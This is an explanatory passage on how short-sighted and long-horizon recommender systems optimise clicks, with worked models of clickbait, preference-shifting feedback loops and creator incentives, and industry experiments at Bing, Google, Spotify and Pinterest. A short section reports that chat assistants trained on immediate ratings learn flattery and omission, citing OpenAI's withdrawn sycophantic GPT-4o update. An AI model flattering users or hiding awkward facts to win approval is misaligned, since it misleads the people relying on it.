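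A user who likes each item with probability p gives an average of p/(1 − p) likes before the first dislike. Under the short-sighted policy, type A users average 3.76 likes and type B users 4.26, for an overall average of about 4.0. The best policy recommends category 1 every time, which raises type A's average to 19 and lowers type B's to 0.11, for an overall average of about 9.55. Because p/(1 − p) rises steeply as p approaches 1, going from 0.79 to 0.95 makes a type A session about five times as long, which more than makes up for losing nearly all of type B's likes.

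The whole difference comes from the first recommendation. If the short-sighted policy had started with category 1 and got a like, the probability of type A would have risen to about 90%. Category 1 would then have had the higher immediate value as well, at 0.87 against 0.79, and the policy would have stayed with it. The policy doesn't start with category 1 because that category has the lower immediate value at the first step.

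Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that the ratio between the best policy and the short-sighted one can be arbitrarily large. Few people leave a real site over one bad suggestion, so the gap in practice is probably smaller than in this example. The better policy more than doubles the average number of likes, which is how Keinan and Ben-Porat measure social welfare, but it is not better for everyone, since nine in ten type B users leave after the first item.

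### Predicting the future without valuing it

A short-sighted system can still predict the future. If a click model learns that people who open a video site at 7:50 a.m. on a weekday are about to leave for work, it will give a two-hour film a low click probability at that time. The prediction that they will soon leave affects the ranking because it helps the model estimate whether they will click now.

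Predicting later clicks is different from optimising for them. Suppose the panda feed's model has learned that a click on the first panda post guarantees four more. The score for the first post is still 0.4 for a panda and 0.5 for a cat, because a one-step objective gives the four later clicks zero weight. A site could also run a second model that accurately predicts which viewers will return next month, but that model has no effect on what the site shows unless the ranking formula uses its output.

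The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* names these differences. The post is about language models, and its author credits GPT-4 with most of the wording, but the distinctions are useful for feeds too. A system has cognitive myopia if it doesn't consider the future at all, and value myopia if it places no value on the future. It is consequence-blind if it chooses without regard to what its choice will cause. A language model that predicts the next move in a recorded chess game may work out the opponent's likely replies, but only to predict that move correctly, since good players choose their moves with those replies in mind.

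In these terms, a Markov decision process with γ at 0 has value myopia, and a contextual bandit is consequence-blind about its users.

### Other meanings of "myopic"

Economists and marketing researchers often call a system myopic because it doesn't explore. In *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a myopic algorithm makes the best recommendation for the moment and ignores the benefit of learning more about the user. The paper's forward-looking algorithm shows the user more niche content to find out what they like, so it earns less at first.

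The two usages classify the same algorithm differently. Cao and colleagues cite the bandit for Yahoo's news panel as an example of maximising clicks in the long run. Xu and colleagues list it among methods that optimise immediate engagement without accounting for later effects on users. Both descriptions are accurate, since the bandit looks ahead only to improve its estimates.

A short memory, such as Navboost's 13-month window, limits the past data a system uses but not how far ahead it looks.

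Sometimes the user is the short-sighted one. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes people who act on both impulse and deliberation, so their clicks may not match what they want. For example, someone might watch one more clip at midnight and regret it in the morning. This kind of short-sightedness is independent of how far ahead the system plans. Even a system that plans a year ahead could turn midnight clicks into a lasting habit, and one that plans only a single step ahead could still serve a viewer who clicks only on things she will be glad to have seen.

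Whether a short-sighted or a far-sighted algorithm serves a platform better can depend on how patient its users are. In the model of Cao and colleagues, two platforms compete for a user who can switch at any moment. A platform that tries out niche content on an impatient user risks losing her to its rival. If she cares only about the present, the myopic algorithm is best for both platforms.

People also call a firm short-sighted if its managers watch only the quarterly figures, but a quarter is a very long horizon in the technical sense. If a user sees 100 posts a day, the system makes about 9,000 choices for that user in a quarter. A manager who raised the weight on replies because it increased visits over the quarter would be taking account of effects thousands of choices later, even if the model predicted only one response at a time.

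Boutilier and colleagues, who wrote the best-known paper describing deployed recommenders as myopic, also call the usual optimisation "local" because each user's recommendations are chosen without regard to other users or the people who make the content. For example, a feed that never shows a specialist's videos may lead her to stop making them, and the few viewers who would have loved them lose out. A system that planned years ahead for each viewer could still fail to account for this loss.

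### How well the description fits deployed systems

Researchers inside the industry have described deployed systems as short-sighted for years. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google Research and YouTube, reports that most practical recommenders estimate the immediate response and don't consider later behaviour. Theocharous and colleagues, writing about work at Adobe Research, agreed the next year. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is more cautious. It describes policies as "traditionally" myopic, but calls optimising long-term engagement a growing trend. In 2023 Boutilier and colleagues still considered most important recommenders myopic. Xu and colleagues made the same claim that year about ad auction systems, where neither the bid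 nor the predicted conversion rate covers anything after the immediate response.

None of these papers counted how many systems were short-sighted. Most also proposed a longer-sighted alternative, which was a reason to stress how short-sighted existing practice was. But engineers at Google, Meta and Adobe were well placed to know what their own companies ran, and had no obvious reason to describe it to their colleagues as cruder than it was.

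Recommenders in 2025 and 2026 are more mixed in what they optimise for. Wang and colleagues write that recommenders have shifted their focus in the past few years from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention (whether users come back). Pinterest uses the rewards they describe in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. This is good evidence that Pinterest has made the shift, but weaker evidence that other companies have.

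Other recent sources suggest that the ranking models have changed less. The *UniRank* benchmark trains and tests 15 recent models on the user's response to the current item. X's published weights fit the same pattern. YouTube has tested reinforcement learning on live traffic, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it tested only one component of the recommender and reported changes in watch time of less than one percent.

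The term "short-sighted" probably still fits most ranking models, but applying it to the whole system around them is riskier, because a company can add longer-term goals through the labels, the weights or a separate component without changing the kind of model that does the scoring. For example, X's published code shows the weight on a reply, but not whether the people who chose it based it on replies or on how often users came back.

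## How one-step choices still change users

A one-step system has no reason to give up clicks today in order to change what a viewer clicks tomorrow. But what the system shows her may change her anyway, just as a few random posts were enough to create some panda fans.

To say that a system changed someone, we need a baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the way a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, and counts any difference as influence. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective changes the person. This definition is deliberately broad. If a system scores points only for choosing at random, and random choices happen to change people, the objective still creates an incentive for influence, although the change itself earns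 no points. Other researchers use the word "incentive" only when the system could score differently by setting the person's preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues include accidental changes because they doubt that these are generally harmless.

### Clickbait wins at one step

A user sees an item's title and picture before she clicks, and its content only afterwards. *Clicks can be Cheating* (2020) defines the clickbait problem as ranking an item with an attractive title and picture but disappointing content above a plainer item that would have satisfied the user more. A model trained only on clicks can easily produce that ranking, because the system logs the click before the user sees the content.

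Carroll and colleagues reduce the problem to one user and two choices. The user starts out trusting the site, and the site can show her clickbait or ordinary news. Clickbait gets a better immediate response but leaves her disillusioned, and a disillusioned user responds less well to whatever comes next. The click probabilities below are invented, but they lead to the same best choices as the paper's model:

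| User's state | Clickbait | News |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Disillusioned | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A one-step system shows the trusting user clickbait because she has a 0.12 chance of clicking it, compared with 0.09 for news. On her next visit she is disillusioned, so the system switches to news, which she now has only a 0.04 chance of clicking. If her trust never returns, ten visits bring an average of 0.48 clicks, compared with 0.90 if the system had shown her news every time.

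A system that plans for two visits instead of one chooses differently. Clickbait followed by news yields 0.16 clicks, and news followed by clickbait yields 0.21, so the system starts with news. If it makes a new two-visit plan at each visit, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. A system that plans for all ten visits does slightly better, getting 0.93 clicks by showing news nine times and clickbait at the end, when there are no later clicks to lose.

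Trust may also recover. If one honest news item restores it, the one-step system alternates between clickbait and news and gets 0.80 clicks over ten visits, still fewer than it would get from news alone.

The user's disillusionment reduces clicks, and clickbait that left the user's trust intact would have scored the same on the first visit. The system causes the disillusionment because it doesn't take that effect into account. By the broad definition, this still counts as an incentive for influence if the baseline is a site that shows ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues choose that baseline because they expect a site that ranks by users' votes to show news by default, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

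Real users probably lose trust gradually rather than after one bad headline. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models this kind of gradual change with "chocolate" items, which are immediately appealing, and "kale" items, which get less engagement now but build it up over time. A user's satisfaction depends on a running balance of what she has seen. Each kale item adds one, each chocolate item subtracts one, and older items count for less. If the balance keeps 90% of its value at each step, it stays between −10 and 10. Starting from zero, one chocolate item moves it to −1, and seven in a row move it to about −5.2.

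A test of only a few items would therefore show chocolate's higher engagement and miss most of the later fall. The paper assumes that satisfaction changes slowly, and cites Google's study of how users learn to ignore advertisements. In both models, though, the harm eventually reduces clicks, so a system with a long enough horizon would learn to avoid it.

### Shown, clicked and shown again

The loop behind the superhero-heavy log distorts a system's estimates even if viewers' tastes stay the same. In another loop, the viewer's tastes change. She sees more football, grows to like it more, clicks on it more often, and so sees more of it.

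A small model makes the steps clear. Suppose a viewer has an interest of x in football and 1 − x in cookery, and clicks a post with a probability of one tenth of her interest in its topic. The feed knows which topic she prefers and shows her that one, except that it picks a share ε of its posts at random from the two topics. Each post then moves her interest a small fraction α of the way towards what she has just seen:

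after a football post: x becomes x + α(1 − x)

after a cookery post: x becomes x − αx

While she prefers football, the feed shows it with probability 1 − ε/2. The average change per post is therefore:

α[(1 − ε/2)(1 − x) − (ε/2)x] = α(1 − ε/2 − x)

This is positive when x is below 1 − ε/2 and negative when x is above it, so her interest tends to settle at 1 − ε/2. The table shows the average path for a viewer who starts with a slight preference for football (x = 0.55), with α = 0.02. It leaves out the small chance that a run of random cookery posts leads her to prefer cookery instead.

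| Share of random posts | Interest after 50 posts | After 100 posts | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A viewer whose interest in football starts at 0.45 loses interest instead. With 20% random posts, her interest settles at 0.10, so two people who began with almost the same tastes end up with very different ones.

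With the same 20% of random posts, the click-through rate rises from 5.4% to 8.2%. The feed follows the same rule throughout, but the viewers have become easier to please. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the model has become better at predicting what people like. Better measurement doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate is correct. The viewer does prefer football by the end, partly because the feed showed her so much of it.

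Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a richer version of this loop. Their recommender is a contextual bandit that estimates a user's tastes from her responses. It treats those tastes as fixed, although each recommendation shifts them towards the recommended item. They too replace the random path of clicks with its average motion, described by differential equations, and study where the system settles. Under certain conditions, the bandit learns the population's preferences correctly despite its false assumption. But algorithms that explore less, and so rely more on their current estimates, can polarise users.

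Other models that Lankireddy and colleagues review give similar results. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2019 that echo chambers and filter bubbles can emerge from the feedback loop between a user and a recommender. Rossi and colleagues modelled news recommendation, with opinions ranging from −1 to 1, and found that less randomness makes the recommendations more effective and the opinions more extreme. Kalimeris and colleagues found that engagement rises while preferences become less diverse.

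These results depend heavily on how people respond to what they see. In the football example, a viewer who gets bored would lose interest with each football post, and the loop would push her towards variety. Dean and Morgenstern studied another possibility, in which people accept what agrees with their views and reject the rest. A random cookery post might then have no effect on a football fan, or put her off cookery further, and exploration would no longer pull her back towards the middle. We can't tell from the mathematics which kind of response is most common, but field experiments that measure people's attitudes can help.

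### When dissatisfied users leave

A site's users can change as a group even if no individual's tastes do. Suppose 1,000 people use a video site whose feed favours sensational clips, and each person sees 100 thumbnails a month. Half of them enjoy the clips and click 12% of the thumbnails, and the other half click 4%. Each month, 10% of those who enjoy the clips leave, and 40% of the others do.

| | At the start | After three months |
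|---|---|---|
| Users who enjoy the clips | 500 | about 365 |
| Other users | 500 | 108 |
| Click-through rate | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Clicks per month | 8,000 | about 4,800 |

The click-through rate has risen by more than a quarter, but the site has lost 40% of its clicks. If the team looks only at the rate, it will think the feed suits its users better than before, which is true of the users who remain. Retraining adds to the effect. The dissatisfied group's share of impressions falls from half to 23% in three months, so the next model learns mostly from people who like sensational clips.

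The team can avoid this mistake by dividing clicks by the number of people who started, including those who left. The figure then falls from 8 clicks a month to 4.8. Total clicks would also show the loss, unless new users replaced those who had left quickly enough to hide it.

Improving the feed later may not bring people back. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models users who choose at each step whether to interact with an app and can return after dropping out. But while a user is away, the app can't affect her opinion of it, and friction can make returning harder than staying. The model also covers cases where a better experience brings in less revenue, so a platform could knowingly accept some departures. Bad experiences may also keep new people away. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a model by Shah and colleagues in which future arrivals depend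 on how similar users fared in the past.

### What producers learn to make

People who make videos and articles also respond to the ranking, and their choices determine what the system can show. Suppose a cook films a useful lesson on boiling eggs. With a plain title, 5% of the people who see it click, and with "You have been boiling eggs wrong", 9% do. The lesson is equally useful either way, but if the site ranks by clicks, the cook has good reason to pick the second title, and her competitors have good reason to copy her. Ranking by clicks is enough to create this incentive, even if the click model doesn't plan ahead.

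*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) models this situation as a bandit problem in which each producer sets its own click rate and the value after the click is fixed. In the paper's simulations, ordinary learning algorithms do badly when producers behave strategically. The platform has to design its algorithm so that producers benefit from choosing the click rates the platform wants. Even then, producers can exploit whatever the platform hasn't yet learned about them.

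Quality can also fall when the platform measures the right thing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, models a platform whose reward is the benefit a user gets from the content, rather than clicks. Producers decide how much effort to put into each new piece. A producer earns 1 whenever the platform recommends it, and effort x subtracts xᶜ from its payoff, where c is at least 1. Producers also take later recommendations into account, discounted by a factor β at each step.

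The platform has to choose a producer for each user before it knows what the producers have made this time, so it relies on their past work. Under Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that the paper adapts, the platform is more likely to choose a producer whose past content would have benefited the user more. The learning rate η sets how strongly past content affects the choice, and the platform spreads a share γ of its choices evenly among all producers.

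Extra effort today therefore can't affect today's recommendation. It can raise the producer's chance at each later step by at most η(1 − γ)x. Adding up those later gains, with discounting and no end in sight, gives at most η(1 − γ)x × β/(1 − β). The effort is worthwhile only if this is at least as large as its cost, xᶜ, which gives a ceiling when c is above 1:

x ≤ [η(1 − γ)β / (1 − β)]^(1/(c − 1))

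The full result includes another factor that lowers the ceiling further as the end of the game approaches.

Learning algorithms usually reduce η over time so that a few new observations can't overturn everything they have learned. If η falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, and c is 2, β is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, the ceiling on effort is 0.81 at step 100, 0.081 at step 10,000 and 0.0081 at step one million. With more impatient producers, at a β of 0.5, these figures are one-ninth as large. In the model, a user's benefit can't exceed the producer's effort, so its ceiling falls too.

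Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for an algorithm that learns only from the responses to the content it recommended. The cause in both cases is slow learning combined with impatient producers, so replacing clicks with a better measure of quality wouldn't be enough. Punishing producers for low-quality work does help, and a simple change to Hedge that adds such a punishment keeps their effort from fading over time.

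The model probably exaggerates the decline on real platforms. Its producers plan all their content at the start and care only about being recommended. A real cook with loyal subscribers would lose some of them if she put less effort into her lessons. The result applies best to producers who rely on recommendations for nearly all of their audience.

### When more engagement means less benefit

Clickbait and user departures both eventually reduce clicks. But a person sometimes keeps clicking on things she would rather not watch, and the click count doesn't show this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model such a person as having an impulsive self, which often decides whether to watch the next item, and a reflective self, which holds her considered preferences. The platform in their model wants to benefit the user but sees only her engagement.

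In a simplified version with invented numbers, each video takes time that the user's reflective self values at 1, and a worthwhile video brings a benefit of 3. After each worthwhile video, another follows with probability q. Once these run out, further videos bring no benefit, but the impulsive self keeps her watching with probability p each time. On average she watches 1/(1 − q) worthwhile videos and then p/(1 − p) that bring no benefit.

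| Feed | q | p | Worthwhile videos | Extra videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile videos | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

The second and third feeds both increase viewing, but offering more worthwhile videos doubles the user's benefit, and making the feed harder to stop removes nearly all of it. A platform that compares total viewing will choose the feed that is harder to stop because the user watches 14 videos on it instead of 11, even though the user's benefit is 1 instead of 19.

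In the last row, viewing would rise to 24 videos if she opened the app. But her reflective self can see that a session would leave her worse off, so she stays away and watches none. If a platform kept making its feed harder to stop watching, engagement would climb steadily and then suddenly collapse.

More engagement therefore means less benefit when the extra viewing is mainly impulsive. How often this happens depends on the content. The calculus tutorial with the most views may well be the best one, because people rarely watch calculus on impulse. But people often watch short clips the way they eat potato crisps, so the number they watch is a poor guide to how glad they are to have watched them.

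A longer horizon doesn't help here as it did with clickbait. A system that maximises clicks over a whole session favours the feed with 14 videos even more strongly, because it counts all nine extra videos. The horizon would have to be long enough to include the user quitting, and at a net benefit of 1 she has no reason to quit. Tracking changes in her tastes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because her preferences never change in this model. The platform needs evidence of what her reflective self thinks, such as her answer to a survey the next morning.

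### Chat assistants and immediate approval

Companies often train chat assistants by asking people to compare answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues compare this method to a myopic recommender. Like a click, a rating given straight after an answer comes before anyone knows whether the answer helped the user. Flattery, a confident tone or leaving out awkward facts can all win the comparison, and they treat sycophancy in chatbots and clickbait in feeds as examples of the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The comparison with feeds is loose, because the people who rate answers during training are often not the people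 who later use the assistant. A flattering answer can therefore win a rating from one person and mislead another, whose disappointment might never be recorded in the training data.

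## Systems deliberately built to optimise beyond the next click

A short-term metric can improve while the service gets worse, which gives companies a practical reason to look past the next click. Researchers at Bing and Google published the best-known cases in search. Both come from A/B tests, in which a company randomly splits its users, changes something for one group and compares the results.

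### A bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. The bug looked like a great success when judged by queries and revenue during the experiment.

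Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. The advertisements also looked more relevant next to worse results, so people clicked them more. The researchers compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

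Suppose 1,000 people each have ten search sessions a month, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity, and type two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that pushes queries per session up to 2.3 raises the total to 23,000 at once. If the same people later cut their sessions from ten to eight a month, the total drops to 18,400. A short test would detect the initial increase but miss most of the later decline.

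Satisfied people come back more often, so sessions per user should go up. Bing made this measure a key part of the criterion for judging experiments. The number of users can't serve as the measure because the experimenter sets the size of each group. A fall in queries per session is good if people still finish what they came to do, but it can also mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues advise against using revenue per user unless measures such as sessions per user hold steady.

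They inferred the long-run loss from how searchers behave, but researchers in Google's search advertising group found a way to measure such a loss directly.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Ad blindness is people's reduced willingness to click on ads after seeing too many poor ones. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) distinguish the effect a company sees during an experiment from the final effect after users have changed their behaviour in response.

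Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't show how much the users themselves have changed. If one group sees more ads than the other, the difference in clicks combines the effect of the different pages with any change in the users. Holidays and unrelated software updates also shift the figures, often by more than changes in the users do.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how to measure whether a change to ads alters users' willingness to click. One group of users gets the changed ads, usually for about three months, while the other gets the normal ones. Then both groups get identical ads. In an invented example, if the first group now clicks 9.4% of the time and the second 10%, the current ads can't explain the gap, so the first group must have become about 6% less willing to click.

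This design gives an answer only at the end, so the researchers added a daily comparison. Each day they drew a new random set of browsers, identified by their cookies, and gave them the changed ads for that day only. Both this set and the original group saw the same ads, but only the original group had been getting them for weeks, so comparing the two each day showed how users' behaviour was changing. In ten such studies, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly.

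A short test can mislead when users' willingness to click falls slowly. As an invented example, suppose extra ads raise income by 5% on the first day, but willingness to click eventually falls by 8%, and the fall after t days is 8% × (1 − e^(−t/60)).

| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +5.0% |
| One week | 0.9% | +4.1% |
| 90 days | 6.2% | −1.5% |
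| Long run | 8.0% | −3.4% |

After a week, the extra ads look like an easy way to make money. After three months they are losing it.

Google made two large changes as a result. In 2011 it altered the formula that ranks search ads to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

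The researchers are Google employees describing their own success, and their summary gives no revenue figures. But the design is strong, and they also found that ad quality predicted how users' behaviour would change, which would be unlikely if the method were only picking up a quirk of long-lived cookies. The studies can't show how advertisers react, but they do show that what a system displays today can change how people respond months later, which the models of clickbait and "chocolate" items assumed.

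### Better signals and forecasts

The least ambitious alternative to optimising for clicks is to optimise for a different immediate response. YouTube did this in 2012, when it began to favour videos that people spent time watching over videos that they only opened. Suppose a sensational video has a 0.12 chance of a click and an average watch time of one minute per click, while a plainer one has a 0.08 chance and an average of six minutes. The sensational video gets more clicks, but the plainer one has a longer expected watch time each time it is shown, at 0.48 minutes compared with 0.12.

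Optimising for watch time rewards clickbait less than optimising for clicks does, because a viewer who leaves at once adds almost nothing. But watch time still measures only the response to one video. It also favours long videos over short ones, and counts an hour that a viewer regrets the same as an hour they are glad of.

A company can optimise beyond the next click by forecasting a later outcome from early signals. Similarly, medical researchers testing a heart drug may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) makes this comparison and lists early signals that a large video service has tried, including the variety of what people watch and how often they return to a topic.

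Google's advertising team worked this way too. Three-month studies were too slow and expensive to run for every change, so the team used its existing studies to build a model that predicts users' later behaviour from ad quality. The team kept the model simple because it had so few studies to learn from. The model worked for changes to which ads appeared, but the team found changes to the look of the page much harder to model.

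Choosing the early signals is difficult because active users do more of everything. Wang and colleagues addressed this at Pinterest by studying people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour on the day between these two periods that predicted who would become more active.

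People who touched on more topics than they recently had, given how many images they had seen, were less likely to become active. Without these adjustments, touching on many topics had appeared to be a good sign. Saving images and exploring several topics in depth were good signs both before and after the adjustments. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

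A signal can predict return visits without causing them. Someone planning a wedding, for example, may save many images and come back often because of the wedding. A feed that leads other people to save more images won't necessarily bring them back, so Pinterest used the analysis only to choose which signals to try in live tests.

### Learning the value of what comes next

Reinforcement learning extends the objective itself. The system estimates Q(s, a), the value of showing item a to a user in state s, counting both the immediate reward and what follows. After the user responds, the system has observed a reward r and a new state s′. It then computes a target:

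target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the items a′ that the system could show next, so the target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The system moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[target − Q(s, a)]

Suppose a viewer clicks a video, which earns a reward of 1, and the best next video has an estimated value of 0.6. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.54 = 1.54. If the old estimate was 0.80 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.874.

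Over many updates, value passes backwards along the sequence. If a documentary tends to start a long evening of viewing, its value rises, and then so does the value of whatever led viewers to it. Since later clicks now count, the system can also get more clicks by changing the viewer, as the panda feed did.

A new policy that learned by trial and error on live users would show them many bad choices along the way. Companies therefore often train on logs from an older policy, which are as lopsided as the superhero-heavy log. This matters for REINFORCE, a method that makes an item more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. The standard correction extends inverse propensity weighting and multiplies each logged choice by a ratio:

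weight = probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the old policy

If the old policy showed a song 2% of the time in a given state and the new one would show it 6% of the time, each logged showing counts three times.

A session contains many choices, so the full correction multiplies many weights. Ten weights of 1.5 multiply to about 58, and ten of 0.5 to about 0.001. A few unusual sessions can then outweigh all the others. Engineers therefore multiply only some of the weights and, as with propensity weights, cap the result. They often also have to estimate the old policy's probabilities, because nobody recorded them.

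### YouTube, Facebook and Spotify

YouTube researchers published two tests of reinforcement learning on live traffic in 2019. Chen and colleagues applied REINFORCE to the stage that picks candidates from millions of videos. They simplified the correction by using only the weight for the current choice. Ie and colleagues trained a system to maximise engagement over the rest of a session. As Maystre and colleagues understand it, a session began when a user clicked a video on the home screen and ended when she left the app or returned to the home screen. To make the calculation manageable, Ie and colleagues assumed that the value of a page of videos is the sum of each video's separate value.

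A session lasts much longer than a click, but habits take much longer than a session to form. Other systems described as long-term optimise only a few items ahead. Maystre and colleagues mention a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4, which means a click five recommendations later counts about 1% as much as a click now.

Facebook had already applied reinforcement learning to notifications, as the 2018 paper *Horizon* describes. The earlier system sent a notification if a model predicted that the person was likely enough to respond. But some people would have opened Facebook anyway. If someone has a 60% chance of visiting today without a notification and a 62% chance with one, she may be quite likely to tap it, but it adds only two percentage points to the chance of a visit. The new system compared the long-run value of sending each notification with the value of not sending it,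 and subtracted a penalty for each one sent. Facebook reported more activity after using the new system for certain types of notification.

Spotify's researchers wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Maystre and colleagues score a show that the user has never heard as:

score = P(listens now) × (1 + expected number of later days on which she listens)

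For each show, Spotify took people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier and counted the days on which each of them returned in the 59 days after discovery. It then trained a model to predict that number from a person's tastes. Suppose one show has a 0.10 chance of a first listen and two expected return days, and another has a 0.07 chance and six. A system that maximises clicks picks the first. Spotify's method multiplies the chance of a first listen by the expected number of listening days, including the first, so it scores the shows 0.30 and 0.49 and picks the second.

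In the first live test, Spotify showed each user one podcast on a banner and followed their listening for 60 days. The old and new methods often agreed. Where they could differ, the new method led to fewer first listens, but people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. Median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so the gain did not come from a few heavy listeners.

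The 81% covers only the recommended show, and some of those minutes could have come from other podcasts. To give a better idea of the overall effect, a larger test measured total podcast listening. For nine weeks, Spotify used the new method to order a row of suggestions near the top of the home screen. By the eighth week, users with the new ordering were listening to 1.7% more podcast minutes than users with the old one. The share who had found a show they kept returning to was 5.4% higher. The difference in total listening took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it. Spotify now uses the method for recommendations to hundreds of millions of people.

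The method is simpler than general reinforcement learning because it assumes a recommendation affects later listening only through the user's relationship with that one show. It therefore counts a new habit of listening to that show but not a wider change in taste. For shows the user already knows, it counts only the extra listening the recommendation causes, much as Facebook's system did with notifications.

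### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers test several ways of optimising for more than the user's immediate response. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Pinterest researchers that learns to rank videos by training on a simulated user. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) use a public log of five billion interactions to train a model that picks candidate songs. Wang and colleagues train Pinterest's ordinary ranking models on labels that include later actions, without using reinforcement learning.

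| Work | Setting | Horizon | Compared with | Main result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Video feed | Rest of the session, γ = 0.75 | Ranking by predicted saves | 15.8% more videos watched for at least 10 seconds, 3.7% more saves | Live test on 40 million users |
| Matveev and colleagues | Music | Rest of the session, γ = 0.9 | Predicting the next song, or the next song the user likes or finishes | Estimated session reward 4.3% and 2.0% higher | Offline, from logs |
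| Wang and colleagues | Pinterest home feed | Rest of the session | Ranking without the added labels | 0.36% more successful sessions | Live test, 1.5% of traffic for 3–4 weeks |

RecoMind uses the existing ranking model to simulate users. The new policy shows a video, the model predicts whether the user would watch, save, hide or leave, and that prediction becomes part of the history for the policy's next choice. The policy starts as a copy of the existing model, so at first it scores videos almost exactly as that model does. In simulation it produced 4.8% more saves, close to the live result.

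The comparison is a fair test of the longer horizon, because both rankers optimise only for saves. It is weaker evidence of how much a normal feed would improve, since most large feeds already combine several predicted responses. Ten seconds is also a low threshold for counting a video as interesting. With γ at 0.75, the first eight recommendations carry 90% of the weight, so the system gives little weight to what happens next week. Ben Ayed and colleagues leave return visits to future work.

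The music result is much less certain because nobody heard the songs that the new policy would have chosen. Matveev and colleagues estimated the policy's gain over the stronger of the two alternatives in three ways. Reweighting the log gives 10%, a model of listeners' responses gives 0.2%, and a combination of the two gives the 2.0% in the table. The reweighted estimate is the least believable because it puts the average session reward at about 1.47, when the sessions in the log averaged 0.59. The correction for old logs does matter, since without it the combined estimate falls from 0.631 to 0.613, slightly below the stronger alternative at 0.618.

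Pinterest's gains are much smaller than RecoMind's, but they are on a different measure. Pinterest counts a session as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click to open an image, and most of the site stays the same for both test groups. In one version of the test, the number of people active each week also rose by about 0.1%, which is some evidence that the effect outlasts the session. Similar labels gave gains of 0.14% to 0.25% on the main measure for Pinterest's search, related images and notifications.

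Wang and colleagues also report a failed attempt to penalise images that people opened and left within a second without doing anything further. Overall figures improved at first, but over time the less regular users became less active and returned less. These users often took less than a second to decide, even when they went on to do something useful, so the penalty wrongly counted some of their good experiences as bad. The team cut the limit to half a second for these users. In the next test, which lasted a month, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both groups.

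Some researchers are trying to optimise over still longer periods. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, treats each meeting between a viewer and a particular video maker as a step, however much time has passed since the last one. The rewards are clicks, longer views, follows and gifts of money. The study reports higher user satisfaction and profits in live tests. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026), a language model chooses which categories to show and a reinforcement learner chooses the items. The paper tests this only on simulated users, so it isn't yet clear whether real people would be more satisfied.

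### Why one-step systems persist

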